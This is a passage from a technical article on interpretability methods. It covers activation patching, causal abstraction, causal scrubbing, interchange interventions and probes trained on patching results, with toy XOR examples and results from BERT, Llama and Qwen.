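Researchers also use patching to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. They choose a map from activations to the algorithm's variables and use it to set one variable to its value from another prompt. Then they check whether the network's output matches the one the algorithm would give. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS uses a linear map, so each variable corresponds to a few directions.

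Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network if the map between them is unrestricted. With nonlinear maps, they achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the score can't be evidence that they had learned the algorithm.

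For example, a network might store two bits, *u* and *v*, at a site with no bypass, and compute *u* XOR *v* in later layers. To test the hypothesis that the network has already computed the XOR at the site, a researcher uses a map that assigns 0 to the activations 00 and 11, and 1 to 01 and 10. To set the XOR to 1, the researcher inserts 01 or 10. The output is then always 1, as the hypothesis predicts, even though the XOR at the site came from the map and the network computes it only later.

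A map that reads *u* and *v* separately also gets a perfect score, since changing either bit changes the output as it should. Grouping activations by the value of a single variable gives {00, 11} and {01, 10} for the XOR map's variable, and {00, 01} and {10, 11} for *u*. Both maps score perfectly, but only the XOR groups match the causal partition.

An over-powerful probe has a similar problem, since its success can reflect its own computation. An over-powerful map also determines which activation is put back, and can even make a network give correct answers that the network wouldn't give by itself. Testing either method on a network with random weights is therefore a useful control.

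Restricting the map to linear functions, like restricting a probe to them, assumes that the network stores information linearly. If the network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it, but a map flexible enough to find it may fit anything. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Even a linear map isn't always safe, since the dormant-direction effect needs only one direction.

### Which errors split groups and which merge them?

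| Source of error | Usual effect on the groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings that never occur with the activation | splits | 00 and 11 in wiring 4, which lead to the same output on every ordinary prompt |
| A dormant direction | splits | the Paris and Rome activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |
| Compensation or spare copies | merges | the values 0 and 1 at one of three sites that vote |
| Opposite effects that cancel in an average | merges | all four activations in wiring 3 when *u* is evenly split |
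| An unrestricted map | either | 00 and 01, which have opposite effects but share a value of *u* |

Unusual surroundings can also merge groups, if the difference between two activations appears only in contexts that the experimenter didn't test.

A researcher can tell from the result which kind of error to suspect. If a patch changes the output, the two activations may differ only in a way that the network never uses in ordinary runs. If the output stays the same, the difference may still matter, but something else in the network has hidden its effect.

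## How can probing and patching be used together?

If 1,000 prompts each give a different activation at a site, patching every activation into every prompt takes a million runs. Grouping the activations by what they predict takes only the 1,000 runs without patching, so a researcher might use those groups to decide which patching experiments to run.

### One experiment per group

Chalupka and colleagues designed an algorithm of this kind for images, as part of a method called causal feature learning. Applied to activations, with a merging step from their 2016 paper, it works as follows:

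1. Group the activations by what they predict about the output.
2. Pick one activation from each group and estimate its effect by putting it into a sample of prompts.
3. Assign this estimate to every other member of the group.
4. Merge the groups whose tested members have the same effect.
5. Train a small network on the results, so that it can estimate the effects of new activations.

For the images of bars, four experiments are enough to find the two causal groups.

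Step 3 relies on the causal coarsening theorem, which gives no guarantee for a deterministic network. In wiring 3 of the small network, where the output is *u* XOR *v* and only *v* comes from the site, the step fails. The observational groups are {00, 11} and {01, 10}. Suppose the researcher tests 00 from one group and finds that it makes the output 1 on 70% of prompts. The algorithm then assigns 0.7 to 11 as well, although the true figure for 11 is 0.3. The final result depends on which activations the researcher happens to test:

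| Activations tested | Measured effects | Groups after merging | Wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 0.7 and 0.3 | {00, 11}, {01, 10} | 11 and 10 |
| 00 and 10 | 0.7 and 0.7 | {00, 01, 10, 11} | 11 and 01 |
| 11 and 01 | 0.3 and 0.3 | {00, 01, 10, 11} | 00 and 10 |
| 11 and 10 | 0.3 and 0.7 | {00, 11}, {01, 10} | 00 and 01 |

Half of the estimates are wrong in every case. Running each tested activation on more prompts doesn't correct them, because the measured effects are already exact. The network trained in step 5 could also score well on held-out activations, because the labels of those activations would contain the same errors.

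### Swapping activations within a group

A researcher can avoid this problem by testing the groups before relying on them. The test is to run a prompt, replace its activation with another from the same group, and check that the output stays the same. In wiring 3, putting activation 11 into a run on prompt 00 changes the output from 0 to 1, and every other swap between different members of a group also flips the output. If *v* is 1 on half of the prompts, two random draws from a group give different activations 42% of the time, so ten random swaps would miss the problem less than 1% of the time.

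These swaps use only prompts whose own activations are in the group, so they can miss differences in effect. Suppose the output is *u* AND *v*, again with *u* from the second route and *v* from the site, and only the prompts 00, 01 and 11 occur. The activations from 00 and 01 both predict an output of 0. Swapping them between their own prompts changes nothing, because *u* is 0 in both. But on prompt 11, patching in the activation from 00 gives 0 and patching in the one from 01 gives 1, so their effects differ.

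A stricter test is to draw two activations from one group, patch each into the same randomly chosen prompt, and compare the outputs. The share of comparisons that disagree bounds the error from step 3. If 1% disagree, the effects of two randomly drawn members of a group differ by at most 0.01 on average.

A grouping can pass either test just by being too fine. If every activation has its own group, as when the output is a sampled token, no group has two activations to swap.

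### How many swaps are enough?

If random swaps change the output at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent swaps all leave it unchanged is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For *r* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 0.049. So if a researcher makes 300 random swaps and none changes the output, *r* is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If one swap changes it, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

This is an exact binomial calculation, which Asiaee notes is possible when each result is either agreement or disagreement. The general bound for averages, used earlier to calculate the 185 and 738 prompts, would guarantee only that the rate is below about 8%.

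The swaps must be independent. Pairing 25 prompts in every possible way gives 300 pairs, but one unusual prompt appears in 24 of them. The researcher must also fix the number of swaps in advance. Someone who restarts the count after each disagreement will eventually see 300 agreements in a row at any disagreement rate below 100%.

Asiaee offers confidence intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. They can also save many runs. In one experiment, a network that reads handwritten digits and a simplified version of it gave the same answer on about 99% of swaps. A method that adapts to how much the results vary needed 64 swaps to show that the true rate of agreement was at least 90%, while one that does not adapt needed 1,141.

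The limit applies only to the kinds of prompts and swaps in the sample. In that experiment, each neuron kept in the simplified network had a 10% chance of being swapped. When Asiaee raised the chance to 50%, agreement fell from 99% to 69%.

An average over swaps can also hide a rare failure. If 0.3% of swaps insert an activation that always changes the output, and the rest succeed, a sample of 300 swaps will contain no failures about 41% of the time.

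Even so, with two observational groups, the number of patched runs falls from a million to 2,076. Estimating one effect per group to within 0.05 takes 2 × 738 runs, and 300 of the stricter comparisons take another 600.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a network usually involves several sites, each of which is supposed to represent some feature of the prompt. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety organisation, tests all of them at once by swapping activations wherever the explanation implies that a swap is harmless. In outline:

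1. State which parts of the network matter, what feature each represents, and how they connect.
2. Draw a reference prompt at random.
3. For each part that feeds into the output and matters, draw another prompt with the same value of that part's feature, and use it in place of the reference prompt for that part.
4. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, use their activations on a prompt drawn without any restriction.
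5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the inputs of each part that matters, working back to the prompt. A single run can therefore combine activations from many prompts.
6. Average the network's performance over many such runs and compare it with its ordinary performance.

In wiring 3, the correct explanation is that the site supplies *v* and the second route supplies *u*. Scrubbing then takes the site's activation from any prompt with the same *v* and the second route's value from any prompt with the same *u*, and the output never changes. A wrong explanation is that the site contains the answer and the second route doesn't matter. Scrubbing then takes the site's activation from the same observational group and *u* from any prompt. If *v* is evenly split, the output is right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

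Redwood Research points out that this tests only whether prompts fall into the right groups. If two features always occur together in the data, they give the same groups, so the test doesn't show which of them the network represents. The test also needs other prompts with exactly the same value of a feature, and there may be none. The post gives the example of a feature that specifies a first name at three positions in a text and a surname at three others. Probably only one text on the web has any given value of that feature.

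Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. According to the explanation, two attention heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and that the first bracket is an opening one, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Redwood measured performance on a scale where 100% is the model's ordinary loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. Specifying how the first two heads work recovered 88%, and specifying how the third works recovered 84%. Specifying both recovered only 72%, in runs that combined up to 51 prompts.

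A simple explanation of induction, the copying behaviour described earlier, recovered 35%. A revised explanation, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added routes through the first layer, recovered 86%.

A score of 72% or 86% is hard to interpret. In a later comment on the post, one of its authors said he or she was "actually pretty confused" about what to make of the numbers. The scores don't measure the share of activations in the right group, because each run makes many swaps and small errors can add up. A score can also be too high if the model has parts that work against the right answer. An explanation that omits those parts lets scrubbing disrupt them, which may improve performance.

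In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial computations whose workings they knew. It identified the true explanations and measured how wrong others were, but they also found some limitations.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the explanation's features unchanged. The tests of causal abstraction described earlier use interchange interventions, which also include swaps that should change the output. These interventions are therefore informative even when no two prompts share a group.

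*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used them to study BERT on pairs of sentences such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The model had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A known algorithm labels these pairs by working out how matching phrases relate, for instance "stale bread" and "bread", and then combining the results. To test whether BERT does the same:

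1. Choose one of the algorithm's intermediate results, such as the relation between the last two phrases, and a site in BERT that may store it.
2. Run the algorithm on a target pair, but set that relation to its value for a source pair. This gives the predicted label.
3. Run BERT on the target pair with the site's activation from the source pair.
4. Compare BERT's label with the prediction, and repeat for many pairs.

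If both pairs have the same relation at that point, BERT's label should stay the same, as in a swap within a group. If the relations differ, the algorithm predicts whether the label changes and to what. BERT reached about 90% accuracy on the task, but *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reported that the interventions showed BERT only partially represented the relations between phrases. The paper therefore proposed training BERT with interchange interventions so that it would represent them fully.

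*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) brings activation patching, causal scrubbing and related methods into one theory, in which an explanation is a simplified causal model of the network.

### How researchers use these tests now

Researchers have adopted causal scrubbing's activation swaps more widely than the complete test. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making it common to remove a component by replacing its activations with those from other inputs, where researchers might otherwise use its average.

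*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws heavily on causal scrubbing but replaces activations with their averages, because its circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's stricter standard. In early results, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to meet than a test with averages. The paper argues that using averages should usually make an explanation look worse, since unusual activations are more likely to harm performance than help it. The examples of dormant directions show that this isn't always true. The paper also checks that removing the parts it considers important destroys performance.

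Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, says its use is limited because it is somewhat annoying to implement and because it makes explanations look bad, which Shlegeris thinks they are. Shlegeris also regrets working on faithful explanations, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful one for anything larger than a toy model. Others replied that the method had worked reasonably well on small models, such as networks trained to do modular arithmetic.

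### Training a probe on effects

When the groups fail a swap test, the researcher can train a probe to predict effects instead of ordinary outputs. In wiring 3, the researcher would label activations 00 and 10 with 0.7, and 01 and 11 with 0.3. A linear probe can fit these labels exactly by reading *v*, so its groups match the causal ones.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did something similar with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each model 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and once with a direct prompt asking for the answer alone. They took the activation at each token of the reasoning, put it into the last position of the direct prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue. They labelled the activation "recovering"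 if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of the activations in Llama and 28% in Qwen were recovering.

For each task, they trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it on questions outside its training set. The score was the probability that the probe ranked a random recovering activation above a random failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

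Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score above 0.5 just by recognising an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two control tasks to check for this:

| Control labels | Selectivity, Llama | Selectivity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One random label for all activations at a position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

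Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's. Shuffling the labels keeps each position's success rate, so the selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263 show that the probes use more than position. However, shuffling also breaks any link between the label and the question. The probes might partly be recognising easy questions, whose activations succeed more often, rather than differences between activations from the same chain.

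Such a probe is useful because its labels come from interventions, so an activation that predicts the right answer but can't produce it in the direct prompt is labeled a failure. Once trained, the probe can also estimate the outcome for a new activation without another patched run. But creating the training labels for Llama required about 1.8 million patched runs per layer.

The limits of the patching experiment also apply to the probe. Each activation was patched into only one prompt, the direct version of its own question, so its label doesn't measure the average effect that defines the causal partition. Patching also puts an activation from the middle of a chain of reasoning into a prompt that asks for no reasoning, a combination that doesn't occur in ordinary runs. The "failed" label covers both patches that lead to a wrong answer and patches that lead to no readable answer.

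Predicting whether a patch will succeed also does not explain why it succeeds. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated a direction by subtracting half the average failed activation from the average recovering one. Rotating the direct prompt's activation to this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written reasoning. They needed the right answers to find these directions, so the result shows that helpful directions exist, but not that the model could find them. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The recovering activations in a task have enough in common for a probe to recognise them on new questions, but the average direction is not enough to produce the right answers.

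More interventions can correct a predictor's mistakes. Chalupka and colleagues trained a network to estimate the effects of their bar images, then used it to find small changes that it predicted would switch an image's effect. They tested the changed images and added the results to the training data. At first almost 40% of the changes failed, but after twenty rounds only about 6% did. A researcher could do the same with activations, though the changed activations might be unlike those the network normally produces.

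### Matching the method to the purpose

A probe used only to monitor a property needs to predict it accurately. If a company wants to flag dangerous requests, for example, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Patching therefore adds little, and it is more useful to test the probe on new topics and formats, where the correlation it relies on may no longer hold.

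Explaining a network's computation requires evidence about what its activations change. A probe can suggest which activations belong together, and the researcher can then test that grouping by swapping activations within and between groups.

Editing a model also requires evidence about effects, but patching a site doesn't measure the effect of editing it. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Hase and colleagues found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact doesn't predict which layer is best to edit. Someone editing a fact should therefore try the edit at several layers and compare the results.
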